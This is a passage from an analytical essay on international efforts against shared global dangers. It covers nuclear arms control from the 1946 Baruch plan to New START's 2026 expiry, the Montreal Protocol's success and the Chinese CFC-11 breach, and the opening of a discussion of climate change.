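The same fear could also lead to much uglier plans. Deudney's *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* counts the American writer James Burnham among the early believers in a world state. Burnham wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly to destroy the Soviet Union quickly and then set up the world government itself.

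### Who disarms first

Meanwhile, officials were working on a narrower plan for a common authority over atomic energy alone. In early 1946 Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired a committee on the subject. David Lilienthal, who ran the government's dams and power stations in the Tennessee Valley, led the board of experts that worked out most of the plan. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, supplied many of the central ideas.

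In March 1946 the board published a plan for an international authority to own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. The board thought inspection would be weak if countries could mine uranium and run reactors for peaceful purposes. The same mines and reactors can supply bombs, so inspectors would have to work out what each government intended. Under the plan, any country that mined uranium itself would be breaking the rules whatever its excuse, and inspectors would only have to detect the mining. The authority would also spread its plants over many countries. A government that seized the plants on its soil would still need perhaps a year to make bombs, and its neighbours could seize the plants on theirs. The board said little about how to punish a country that broke the rules.

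President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to a new United Nations commission. On 14 June, Baruch told the delegates that they had to choose between "the quick and the dead", and that failure would damn every man to be "the slave of fear". *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) opens with these lines. Baruch thought a law without penalties was worthless, so he added swift and certain punishment for offenders and insisted that no country could veto that punishment. He also softened the proposal that the authority own the mines outright.

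Five days later Andrei Gromyko proposed the Soviet alternative, a treaty that would ban making or using atomic weapons. Countries with such weapons would have three months to destroy their stocks. Each government would punish offenders under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

The American plan looked like a trap to Moscow. The Soviet Union would first let in surveyors and inspectors, who would learn where its uranium and factories were and so which sites were worth bombing. It would then end its own bomb project and place its mines under an authority in which the United States and its friends had most of the votes. The Americans would give up their bombs only at the last stage, on a timetable they could largely control. If the arrangement collapsed halfway, only the United States would have the weapons and the people who knew how to make more. If the majority accused the Soviet Union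 of cheating along the way, it would have no veto to stop the punishment. Yoder notes that some Americans could see this too. In 1948 the editor of the *Christian Century*, a liberal Protestant magazine, wrote that Moscow might take any attack on its veto as a step towards an atomic war against it, approved by an American-led majority.

Washington had equally good reasons to distrust Gromyko's plan. The United States would have to destroy the world's only atomic bombs within three months and take Stalin's word that he was not building his own, because there would be no inspectors to check inside the closed Soviet Union. The Red Army would still be in central Europe, where the Americans had relied on the bomb to balance it. If Stalin cheated, he might become the only leader with atomic weapons, and his veto would let him block United Nations action against him.

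The American and Soviet governments both said they wanted a world without atomic bombs. They disagreed about the order of the steps toward disarmament, because each plan left one side exposed until the last step was complete. A more frightening weapon made this problem harder, since it made it more dangerous to be the unarmed side in the meantime.

The commission approved the American plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had little effect because the plan needed Soviet consent. Probably neither leader would have carried out his own proposal. Stalin had ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945, and Truman warned Baruch not to throw away the American gun until other countries were unable to arm. The American navy tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the negotiations. Even so, the Baruch plan is the closest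 a great power has come to formally offering to take the third step and place its most powerful weapon under a common authority that could bind it.

### From nine warheads to seventy thousand

After 1949 the United States and the Soviet Union built bombs faster than almost anyone had expected. The world had just under 30,000 warheads in 1962 and about 70,000 at the peak in 1986, nearly all of them American or Soviet. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts the total at 12,187 in January 2026, more than four-fifths below the peak. However, *Forces nucléaires mondiales* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI, 2026) shows that the total is now a poor measure of what is happening to nuclear arsenals.

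| Estimated warheads, nine countries | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed | 3,912 | 4,012 |
| In military stockpiles, including those deployed | 9,614 | 9,745 |
| Retired | 2,627 | 2,442 |
| Total | 12,241 | 12,187 |

The total fell by 54 only because the number of retired warheads fell by 185. The military stockpiles, which governments could use, grew by 131 warheads. Russia accounts for 91 of these, China for 20, and India and North Korea for ten each.

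At some point in this build-up the danger became existential in the strict sense, though nobody can say in which year. People had talked about the end of humanity since 1945, but Deudney points out that they had no clear account of how a war would kill people far from the explosions and fallout. In the 1970s scientists found that smoke and gases from many nuclear explosions could destroy much of the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. In the 1980s they calculated that soot from burning cities could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests for years, an effect they called nuclear winter. Deudney describes the likely toll of a large war as anywhere from billions of deaths to human extinction, and even the lower end of that range could destroy civilization. Researchers still disagree about how much soot would rise and how long it would stay up.

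Nuclear winter would also make it harder for one state to escape the nuclear danger alone, a possibility that had weakened the realists' hope. A first strike that destroyed every enemy missile would save the attacker from retaliation but not from the smoke of the cities it had burned. Deudney calls this self-assured destruction. It made the nuclear danger more like a natural hazard, which Russians and Americans had the same interest in avoiding. Gorbachev later said that the research on nuclear winter had influenced him, but many strategists carried on as before, partly because they doubted the models.

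### Thirteen days in October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis was the closest the world has come to testing whether a shared existential threat can create a world community. American spy planes found the Soviet Union building missile sites in Cuba, President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and for nearly two weeks people in both countries were at risk of dying in the same nuclear war. On 27 October a Soviet crew shot down an American plane over the island and killed its pilot. On the same day the captain of a Soviet submarine, harassed by American ships, apparently considered firing a nuclear torpedo before a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped to calm him. Deudney reports that evidence released over the last few decades shows the two sides came closer to nuclear war than historians had thought, and that they avoided it partly through "dumb luck".

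Americans responded to the Cuban missile crisis by rallying behind their own president, John F. Kennedy, whose approval rating rose by about a dozen points. According to Yoder, even the president of the United World Federalists sent Kennedy three telegrams congratulating him on his handling of the crisis. Fidel Castro, whose country a nuclear war would have destroyed first, urged Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, to strike the United States with nuclear weapons if the Americans invaded Cuba.

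The two leaders were more affected. At the height of the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that they were pulling on opposite ends of a knotted rope, and that the harder they pulled, the tighter the knot would get. He agreed to take the Soviet missiles out of Cuba. Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and secretly to remove American missiles from Turkey. Both men seem to have recognized a common danger, but they were also making a trade because each wanted something, and neither had to feel anything for the other's country to make it.

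The first lasting result was the hotline, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow that the two governments agreed to set up in June 1963. They did so because Washington had taken about twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's key letters. In August the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

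The crisis was only one cause of this partial test ban. Deudney notes that historians widely credit public alarm about fallout, the radioactive dust that tests were spreading through everyone's air and food. Fallout fit the realists' hope much better than Soviet missiles did, because an American child could absorb it from an American test, and no country gained by poisoning its own milk. Kennedy had wanted to ban underground tests as well, but negotiators could not agree on inspections. The Americans asked for seven a year on Soviet soil, and Khrushchev offered three. They banned only the tests that each side could detect from a distance, which avoided the inspection problem that Baruch and Gromyko had failed to solve.

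Testing then moved underground, where both superpowers carried out more tests than they had before the treaty. France and China refused to sign, and China exploded its first bomb in 1964. The crisis also did not reduce the arsenals. In 1962 the United States had about 25,500 warheads and the Soviet Union about 3,300. A senior Soviet diplomat is said to have told an American afterwards that his country would never let itself be caught in such a position again, and by 1986 the Soviet Union had around 40,000 warheads. The two governments became more careful with each other and later negotiated limits on their missiles, but neither proposed putting its weapons under a common authority.

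### Marches and summits

Fear of nuclear war surged again in the early 1980s, when both sides were placing new missiles in Europe and President Ronald Reagan was expanding the American arsenal. In June 1982, up to a million people marched in New York to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons. That autumn, eight of the nine states that voted on the freeze supported it. But in 1984 Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against a candidate who supported it. Many Americans evidently wanted the arms race to stop, but not enough to change their vote. In the Soviet Union, the police harassed the few people who tried to organize an independent peace movement.

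The leaders then changed course, and Deudney gives much of the credit to what he calls nuclear one-worldism, the view that nuclear weapons have tied the survival of all countries together and that politics must change accordingly. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in Moscow in 1985, came close to making this official doctrine. Marxists had taught that the workers were the class whose interests coincided with those of humanity. Gorbachev's thinkers gave that role to the whole human species because they believed nuclear weapons had changed the material conditions of politics. Soviet scientists had already been discussing arms control with Western colleagues for years at the Pugwash conferences. Reagan was a less obvious convert, but Deudney traces his dislike of nuclear weapons to his activism in the Los Angeles peace movement of the late 1940s.

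Reagan and Gorbachev first met in Geneva in November 1985 and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Two weeks later, Reagan told a school audience in Maryland that he had also suggested to Gorbachev that the two of them would soon forget the local differences between their countries if creatures from another planet threatened the earth. Gorbachev said in a 1987 speech that he would not dispute the idea but thought it was too early to worry about such an invasion.

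Reagan repeated the idea at the United Nations that September, saying that an alien threat would quickly make the differences between countries vanish. He then asked whether war itself was not an alien force already among us. Reagan had noticed a real difficulty, although the remark is usually told as a joke about him. He had raised the idea with Gorbachev, the one man with whom he already shared a danger of about that size, and he still had to imagine an outsider to picture the two of them on the same side. Calling war the alien did not solve the problem, since any war would have come from Moscow or Washington.

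Reagan's favourite project showed how tempting it remained for a country to protect itself alone. He wanted a shield in space that would shoot down missiles, and he offered to share it, but Gorbachev did not believe him. A country with even an imperfect shield might strike first and hope to stop whatever missiles the enemy had left, so the Soviets saw the shield as part of an attack. At Reykjavik in October 1986, the two men seriously discussed abolishing nuclear weapons, but the talks broke down over the shield.

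In December 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty to eliminate all their countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 of these missiles by 1991, while inspectors from the other side watched. Another treaty in 1991 cut their long-range weapons. Deudney says that the ideas of one-worldism "catalysed and guided" this diplomacy, although he admits that historians still argue about why the Cold War ended as it did. The Soviet economy was failing, and Gorbachev had good reason to cut weapons to save money, whether or not he cared about humanity's survival.

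There was even a small sign of the fourth step. When an earthquake killed about 25,000 people in Soviet Armenia in December 1988, the United States sent help, and Moscow accepted large-scale American aid for the first time since the Second World War. The disaster had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, and both the offer and the acceptance would have been surprising five years earlier. Still, governments often send disaster relief to countries with which they share no community, and this aid cost little. The American programme that helped dismantle Soviet weapons in the 1990s cost far more, but the money was spent on making Americans safer.

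The limited goodwill did not last once the fear had faded. The United States left its treaty with Moscow on missile defences in 2002. In 2019 it left the 1987 missile treaty, citing Russian violations. In 2022, Russia joined the United States, China, Britain and France in repeating the sentence from Geneva about nuclear war, and seven weeks later it invaded Ukraine.

### No limits after New START

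New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev had signed it in 2010. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), the treaty limited each country to 1,550 strategic warheads deployed on 700 missiles and bombers, and let each inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19, and the war in Ukraine prevented them from resuming normally. Other nuclear agreements survive, including the partial test ban and the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, but none limits how many warheads Russia or the United States may deploy.

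Moscow had offered to keep to the old limits for another year if Washington did the same. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), a Russian newspaper article published six months after the limits expired, reports that the Americans were not interested because they wanted a better agreement that included China. A source told the paper that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in further proposals. DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026) reports that by late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, was saying that talks should have begun "yesterday". The Kremlin has an interest in appearing reasonable, and an offer to observe limits without inspections is easy to make.

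The dispute resembles the one in 1946, but with more countries involved. The United States will not accept limits that leave China free to build more weapons. China, which has about 620 warheads, says the United States and Russia, with more than 5,000 each, should make large cuts before it accepts any limit. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reports that Russia wants British and French weapons to count as well. President Macron has announced that France will enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size, arguing that to be free the French must make their adversaries fear them. Each position is defensible on its own, but together they give every country a reason to wait for another to act first.

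On 19 November 2026, forty-one years to the day after Reagan and Gorbachev first met, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin held the first summit of the three largest nuclear powers in Shenzhen, China. "We are really making history," Trump said, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). The three leaders talked for a little over an hour. Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, reports that Xi called for a world free of nuclear weapons and suggested a crisis communication link between the three capitals. The leaders promised further dialogue and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, but they announced no limits on any weapon.

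Some of what they did agree on works against a common authority. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) reports that their declaration left out the wars in Ukraine and Iran but called for state officials to be immune from prosecution by the International Criminal Court. Deudney's plan for nuclear security, by contrast, would make leaders personally liable in court for breaking the rules on nuclear weapons.

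### Why governments went no further

Eighty years of nuclear danger have produced widespread alarm and many agreements, but not a world community, or even an authority that could make a nuclear power give up its weapons. Two recent accounts differ over how disappointing this is.

Deudney considers arms control a real but partial success. He distinguishes three schools on the bomb. One treats it as a powerful new weapon that states can manage with better strategy, and another would use treaties to stabilize the rivalry between states. The third, his own, holds that states can no longer protect anybody and that the world's political order must change. He thinks treaties have slowly put parts of the third school's programme into practice through test bans, nuclear-free regions, inspections and deep cuts. In reply to critics who see the recent collapse of arms control as proof that it failed,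 he argues that it worked but governments failed to keep it up.

The numbers give him some support. The warheads that the two sides dismantled after 1986 stayed dismantled when New START expired, and replacing them would take many years and a great deal of money. But an arrangement that works only while governments choose to maintain it is an agreement in the sense of the second step, with that step's usual weakness. A party to New START could leave on three months' notice. Deudney's proposed nuclear union would also let its members withdraw, because he fears a world state that nobody could restrain. He would reduce the risk by dismantling every deployed weapon and storing the means of rebuilding them in guarded sites that all members could monitor, so that a government that left would need time before it could threaten anyone. Like the Acheson-Lilienthal report, his plan relies on early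 warning and would need governments to disarm in an order they could all accept.

Deudney also takes seriously Niebuhr's complaint that a distant danger moves people less than a present grudge. He wants schools in every member country to teach the same lessons about nuclear war and leaders to renew their oaths to the union at regular ceremonies. He even suggests that the members might occasionally explode a nuclear bomb together in a remote place, with the people responsible for nuclear weapons watching from as close as is safe. This is less mad than it first sounds, because few people now in office have seen a nuclear explosion, and it is hard to think of another way to make the danger vivid without an enemy.

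Lewis-Jones is much less satisfied. He asks why governments keep preparing for a nuclear war that they admit would destroy them, and he concludes that survival cannot be their guide. His answer comes from the study of "ontological security", a state's secure sense of what it is, as distinct from its physical safety. States get this security from familiar routines, including dangerous ones. He draws on the work of Jennifer Mitzen, who argued in 2006 that a conflict can be good for a state's identity even while it threatens the state's existence.

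Suppose, for example, that the town of Alder has guarded its buried explosives for eighty years. The guards are its most respected citizens, its children learn that the guards saved the town, and everyone has a settled view of the town of Birch. An offer to remove both towns' explosives would make Alder safer but leave its people unsure of their town's purpose. On this view, fear of the common danger has become part of how each town distinguishes itself from the other, which is nearly the reverse of what the realists hoped for.

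Trump's comment at Shenzhen, quoted by Kang, that "once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard not to have them", could be evidence for this theory, but it could equally be evidence for several others. Lewis-Jones infers states' psychological needs from the behaviour he wants to explain, so the theory is difficult to test. It does fit Gorbachev, who changed his country's account of itself and cut its weapons, and South Africa, which dismantled its bombs as apartheid was ending. But the argument's main inference is too hasty, since a government may keep nuclear weapons because it believes giving them up would be even more dangerous. Ukraine handed over the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s, and Russia later invaded it. Moscow had kept control of the launch codes, however, so it is unclear how much protection the warheads would have given. Nathan Sears, whom Lewis-Jones cites,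 puts more weight on rivalry between great powers, an explanation that doesn't require a theory of national psychology.

The main rival explanation is that deterrence appeared to be working, so no larger change seemed necessary. If each side can destroy the other even after a surprise attack, neither has a reason to attack first. Fear of retaliation then keeps the peace between people who still dislike each other, without requiring trust or a shared authority.

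Few realists found the idea of nuclear deterrence obvious at first. Harrington (2016), in *Power, violence, and nuclear weapons*, points out that in the 1950s and 1960s nobody had evidence that a nuclear arms race could end peacefully, and that Morgenthau thought such an ending no more realistic than a world state. By the end of the Cold War, most American realists believed in deterrence. Harrington attributes much of the change to Kenneth Waltz, who treated power as something a state has, like money, so that even an unused arsenal can count as security. She regards this as an unproven assumption of his theory, but the peaceful end of the Cold War made it more persuasive.

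Deterrence explains some facts better than Lewis-Jones does. Campbell Craig, who wants a world government, concedes in E-International Relations' *Interview* (2024) that since 1945 no country has attacked a nuclear power with the aim of threatening its survival. Deterrence has more trouble explaining the 70,000 warheads, because a few hundred that could survive an attack would have been enough to deter one. Military planners wanted many more because they hoped to win any war by destroying the enemy's weapons before launch, and because the armed services competed for money. Some of that excess was probably routine.

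Craig's main objection is that deterrence has to keep working for as long as states have nuclear weapons. The record is weaker evidence about this than people tend to assume. Suppose, for simplicity, that the chance of a nuclear war between great powers has been the same every year since the Soviet Union got the bomb in 1949.

| Chance of war in any one year | Chance of no war from 1949 to 2026 | Chance of no war in the next 100 years |
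|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 93 percent | 90 percent |
| 1 percent | 46 percent | 37 percent |
| 3 percent | 10 percent | 5 percent |

The real risk has certainly varied, and was much higher in October 1962 than in 1995. But even if it had been constant, 77 years of peace would be only about twice as likely with a yearly risk of one in a thousand as with one in a hundred. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally probable should now consider the lower one about twice as probable, which still leaves about a one-in-three chance that the higher one is right.

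## The ozone layer

Governments have been more successful in protecting the ozone layer than in dealing with any other global danger, and they began during the Cold War. Ozone is a form of oxygen that collects in the stratosphere, mostly 15 to 35 kilometres up, where it absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The gases that destroyed it came largely from refrigerators, spray cans and foam. No country could aim these gases at an enemy, and they harmed the country that released them as well as others. Fagley's objection, that people fear a particular country rather than the danger itself, therefore hardly applied.

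The main cause of ozone depletion was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Manufacturers liked them because they don't burn, poison people or react with much. Because they are so unreactive, nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, and over several years they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom then takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂). When the resulting chlorine monoxide meets a single oxygen atom, the two oxygen atoms pair up and release the chlorine (ClO + O → Cl + O₂). One chlorine atom can repeat this cycle about 100,000 times before another reaction removes it.

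The damage is much faster over Antarctica. The US ocean and atmosphere agency, NOAA (2026), explains that a ring of winter wind called the polar vortex traps air cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles turn harmless chlorine compounds into ones that destroy ozone when the sun returns in spring.

In the 1980s, governments expected ozone loss to cause more skin cancer and cataracts, poorer harvests of some crops and harm to plankton. These dangers were not existential. Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues calculated in 2009 that if CFC production had kept growing by 3 percent a year with no controls, two-thirds of the world's ozone would have gone by 2065, and sunburning radiation in northern summers would have more than doubled. That might have threatened civilization through the food supply, but people would presumably have stopped making the gases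 well before then.

### From spray cans to a hole over Antarctica

Two chemists in California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed in 1974 that CFCs would destroy ozone. They worked this out from laboratory chemistry, and nobody had yet measured a loss. Many Americans gave up CFC spray cans anyway, and the United States banned most of them in 1978. This was an easy sacrifice, since other propellants were cheaper and a roll-on deodorant worked as well. Western European governments, with chemical exports to protect, mostly did much less.

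In March 1985 about twenty countries signed the Vienna Convention, promising to study the ozone layer and share what they learned. They did not commit to cutting ozone-depleting chemicals. Two months later three British scientists, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, reported that October ozone levels over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s, a drop that no model had predicted.

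On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve CFC use by the end of the century, largely on the strength of the older theory. Scientists had not yet established what caused the Antarctic hole, so the negotiators tried to keep it out of their talks. The hole did more to tighten the treaty afterwards. In early March 1988 the chemical company DuPont told three senators that it saw no reason to cut CFC production sharply. An international panel then reported that ozone was already falling over the northern hemisphere and that CFCs were very probably to blame for the Antarctic hole. Within ten days, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

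In London in 1990 the members agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries. In Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996 and added hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) to the list of controlled gases. Companies were using HCFCs as replacements because they do less damage to the ozone layer. Poorer countries had until 2010 to give up CFCs.

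If the treaty's members cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds vote can tighten the limits on a gas it already covers, and the decision binds those who voted against it. Since 1990 the majority has also had to include most of the rich members and most of the poor ones. This unusual rule takes the treaty beyond an ordinary agreement and part of the way to a common authority. It falls short of one because members have always settled such matters by consensus, new gases need a separate amendment that each country may decline to ratify, and a member can leave on a year's notice.

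### What Washington stood to gain

In 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated what cutting CFCs would be worth to the United States. The economist Scott Barrett used its figures in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) to explain why the US government pressed so hard for a treaty.

| Billions of 1985 dollars, United States only | Benefits | Costs | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States cuts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
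| The Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |

Most of the benefit came from preventing some five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165. Such figures depend heavily on the monetary value placed on a life and the weight given to the distant future. But even if the agency had exaggerated the benefits fiftyfold, unilateral cuts would have been worth about $27 billion to the United States and cost $21 billion. The country therefore had no reason to free-ride, and it stood to gain another $2,200 billion at no extra cost if others joined in.

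In May 1987 newspapers reported that Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, had suggested hats, sunglasses and sun lotion as an alternative to a treaty. Like the deep shelter in the nuclear case, these would let individuals protect themselves from a common danger, but environmentalists pointed out that they would not protect fish and crops. President Reagan, who had had skin cancers removed from his nose, backed the strict position.

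The industry was also small enough to deal with. A few chemical companies in the United States, Western Europe and Japan made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Once these companies expected limits everywhere, the largest had good reason to want the same limits for their competitors. They also had a chance to sell the replacements, which cost several times as much. Some users did even better, such as electronics firms that had cleaned circuit boards with CFCs and found that they could use water instead, or change their soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning.

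### A country that would rather stay out

Few governments had as much to gain from protecting the ozone layer as the US government did. Dark-skinned populations get much less skin cancer, and in 1987 most families in China and India did not yet own a refrigerator. Such countries could use CFCs to catch up cheaply with richer ones, and would benefit from other countries' cuts whether or not they joined the Montreal Protocol.

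The negotiators answered this with limits on trade. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members or, later, sell CFCs to them. They also had to stop importing refrigerators and air conditioners containing CFCs from non-members. Barrett argues these limits changed the kind of problem governments faced. Suppose a country trades equally with 100 others. Giving up CFCs would cost it 10 million dollars a year and spare it 2 million in damage from ultraviolet light, a net loss of 8 million. Without the trade limits, it stays out no matter how many others join. Now suppose members and non-members stop trading in these goods, and each lost partner costs the country 200,000 dollars.

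| Other countries that have joined | Yearly loss if it joins | Yearly loss if it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 million | 0 |
| 40 | 20 million | 8 million |
| 70 | 14 million | 14 million |
| 100 | 8 million | 20 million |

These numbers are invented to illustrate the mechanism. The country does better by joining only once there are more than 70 members, even though it cares no more about the ozone layer than before. Each new member raises the cost of staying out for the remaining countries. If the members also pay the full 10 million cost of giving up CFCs, the tipping point falls from 70 to 45.

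A treaty of this kind could easily fail at the start, when it has few members. To avoid this, the Montreal Protocol took effect only after eleven countries accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals had ratified it. Barrett also stresses that the threat to restrict trade with non-members was credible. Members would have wanted to carry it out, because otherwise CFC factories could have moved to non-member countries and undone the members' own cuts. In practice, members rarely had to impose the restrictions.

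South Korea, which exported refrigerators and had been expanding its own CFC production, joined in 1992 with the trade limits in mind. China and India held out for money. The fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if those two countries joined. Both had joined by 1992. The effect of the trade rule is hard to separate from that of the money, and China and India might have held out much longer if no money had been offered. Every country has since joined, including North Korea.

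### Factories in Shandong

Members have now phased out about 99 percent of the gases the treaty was written to control. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These dates come from the latest full scientific assessment, published in 2022, as reported in the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

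The size of the hole in any one year is a poor guide to this recovery. The hole was among the smallest in decades in 2025, but it was the seventh-largest in 48 years of records in 2026, when the polar vortex was unusually strong. NOAA scientists estimate that the 2026 hole would have been one or two million square miles larger if chlorine had remained at its 2000 levels.

The most serious known breach involved CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam. All members were supposed to stop making it by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012, and that somebody was probably making it again. A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air samples from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. By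 then Environmental Investigation Agency campaigners had telephoned and visited Chinese foam makers, several of whom said openly that they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better.

Chinese officials raided factories, closed some illegal plants and tightened their testing, but maintained that what they found was too small to explain the measurements. Global emissions then fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, roughly to their level before the rise. No other member had cut off trade or punished China.

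Baruch and Gromyko could never have settled a suspected breach this way. The South Korean and Japanese stations could sample air blown over from China without anyone's permission, whereas a bomb factory can be hidden from anyone not allowed inside. The offenders were also small companies breaking Chinese law. Beijing gained little from them, and stopping them did not leave it weaker against a rival. The treaty's secretariat has no police and relied on China's. If a large state had wanted to cheat as a matter of policy, probably nothing in the treaty except the trade limits could have stopped it.

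This kind of detection requires continued air sampling. *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (Arete News, 2026) reports a warning from the World Meteorological Organization that the world is losing its ability to follow the recovery. The treaty also does not restrict CFCs and similar gases that factories use up in making other chemicals, because the negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 percent would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) finds that these emissions are slowing the recovery. *Repair delayed* (Down To Earth, 2026) reports that such use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, and estimates the delay over the middle latitudes at about seven years. Members can correct this fault in the treaty's rules if they choose to.

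### Does working together change loyalties?

In *A Working Peace System* (1943), the Romanian-born scholar David Mitrany argued that governments should set up a separate agency for each practical job that crosses borders, such as running railways or fighting disease, and give it only the powers that job requires. He thought federalists were wrong to begin with a constitution. He expected people to see that the agencies worked and come to depend on them. One job would lead to the next, and habits of cooperation would slowly build a community that no treaty could have created. Ernst Haas, an American political scientist who studied the early European Community, later made this theory, called functionalism, more exact by claiming that cooperation would spill over from one field into others and that loyalties would follow.

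Functionalism offers a way for Niebuhr's "social tissue" to grow with very little fear. The astronomer Carl Sagan hoped for something similar from the response to ozone depletion. *Protecting the ozone layer for people, nature and climate stability*, a United Nations speech carried by EIN Presswire, quotes his remark that the ozone hole might tell of "a newfound talent to work together". After almost forty years, it should be possible to see whether cooperation has spread and loyalties have changed.

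The best evidence that cooperation spread beyond ozone is the Kigali Amendment of 2016. Companies had replaced CFCs and HCFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Although HFCs were a climate problem rather than an ozone problem, members of the ozone treaty agreed to cut them by at least 80 percent over about three decades, with later dates for poorer countries. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) gives an estimate that the cuts will avoid 0.3 to 0.5 degrees of warming by 2100. By September 2025, 164 members had ratified the amendment, according to WMO.

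The extension of the ozone treaty to HFCs fits Mitrany's account of how cooperation spreads. The same officials were already meeting every year, the same scientific panels could advise them, and the fund already had experience paying refrigerator factories to change their gas. Countries that had once held out for money had since received it. But the extension was a small step, because HFCs came from the same companies and went into the same machines, and the ozone treaty had itself created much of the demand for them. As before, American manufacturers had replacements to sell, and trade limits on non-members will apply from 2033. The treaty's methods did not spread to the much larger problem of coal, oil and gas. The Paris Agreement, adopted ten months before the extension, has no trade limits. Nor did cooperation on ozone noticeably help with nuclear weapons, although the two superpowers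 worked together on both subjects in 1987.

The case that the ozone threat changed people's loyalties is much weaker. Peter Haas, another American political scientist, argued in 1992 that an international network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials, who shared beliefs about the problem, did a great deal to produce the treaty. These people may well feel some bond, but they number in the hundreds or low thousands, and most people the treaty protects have probably never heard of it.

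The fund looks more promising, since rich countries have used it to pay for changes in poor ones for more than thirty years. But the American figures show that helping other countries to stop was an excellent bargain for the donor, so the payments alone are weak evidence of fellow feeling. Recent negotiations did not produce especially generous funding. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that the treaty's experts put the need for 2027 to 2029 at between 1.23 and 1.69 billion dollars. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, members settled on 695 million, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026). That would be a cut of more than a quarter from the record 965 million that KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) gives for the previous three years.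 The two sums have the same digits in a different order, which suggests a misprint, but either is far below the experts' estimate.

A functionalist could fairly object that the ozone treaty was a weak test. Mitrany expected people to grow attached to agencies that served them, as they might to a good railway, but the treaty left most of the work to national governments and private firms. Someone whose refrigerator contains a different gas has no reason to feel grateful to anyone abroad. The objection is sound, but it also applies to most global dangers, because success usually means that nothing happens to the people protected.

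Iran also sent a delegation to the Kigali meeting. Tehran Times' *MOP38* (2026) reports that Hossein Shahbaz, the head of Iran's ozone unit, called for continued global cooperation and said that American and Israeli attacks on the country's infrastructure had delayed its ratification of the Kigali Amendment. This explanation is convenient for Iran, but all three countries had belonged to the ozone treaty for more than thirty years when the attacks took place.

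## Climate change

Governments tried to handle global warming as they had handled ozone depletion, with a general convention in 1992 and binding limits on emissions afterwards. Carbon dioxide, like CFCs, does the same harm wherever it is released, and no army can aim it at an enemy. But it comes mostly from coal, oil and gas, which still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy and are much harder to replace than CFCs were.

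Whether climate change is an existential threat depends partly on whose existence is at stake. The world has warmed by about 1.4 degrees Celsius since the late nineteenth century. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports a United Nations estimate that current policies could raise that to 2.8 degrees by 2100. That much warming would kill a great many people, but few climate scientists expect it to destroy civilization. The danger probably falls short of the definition, though nobody can rule out something much worse.

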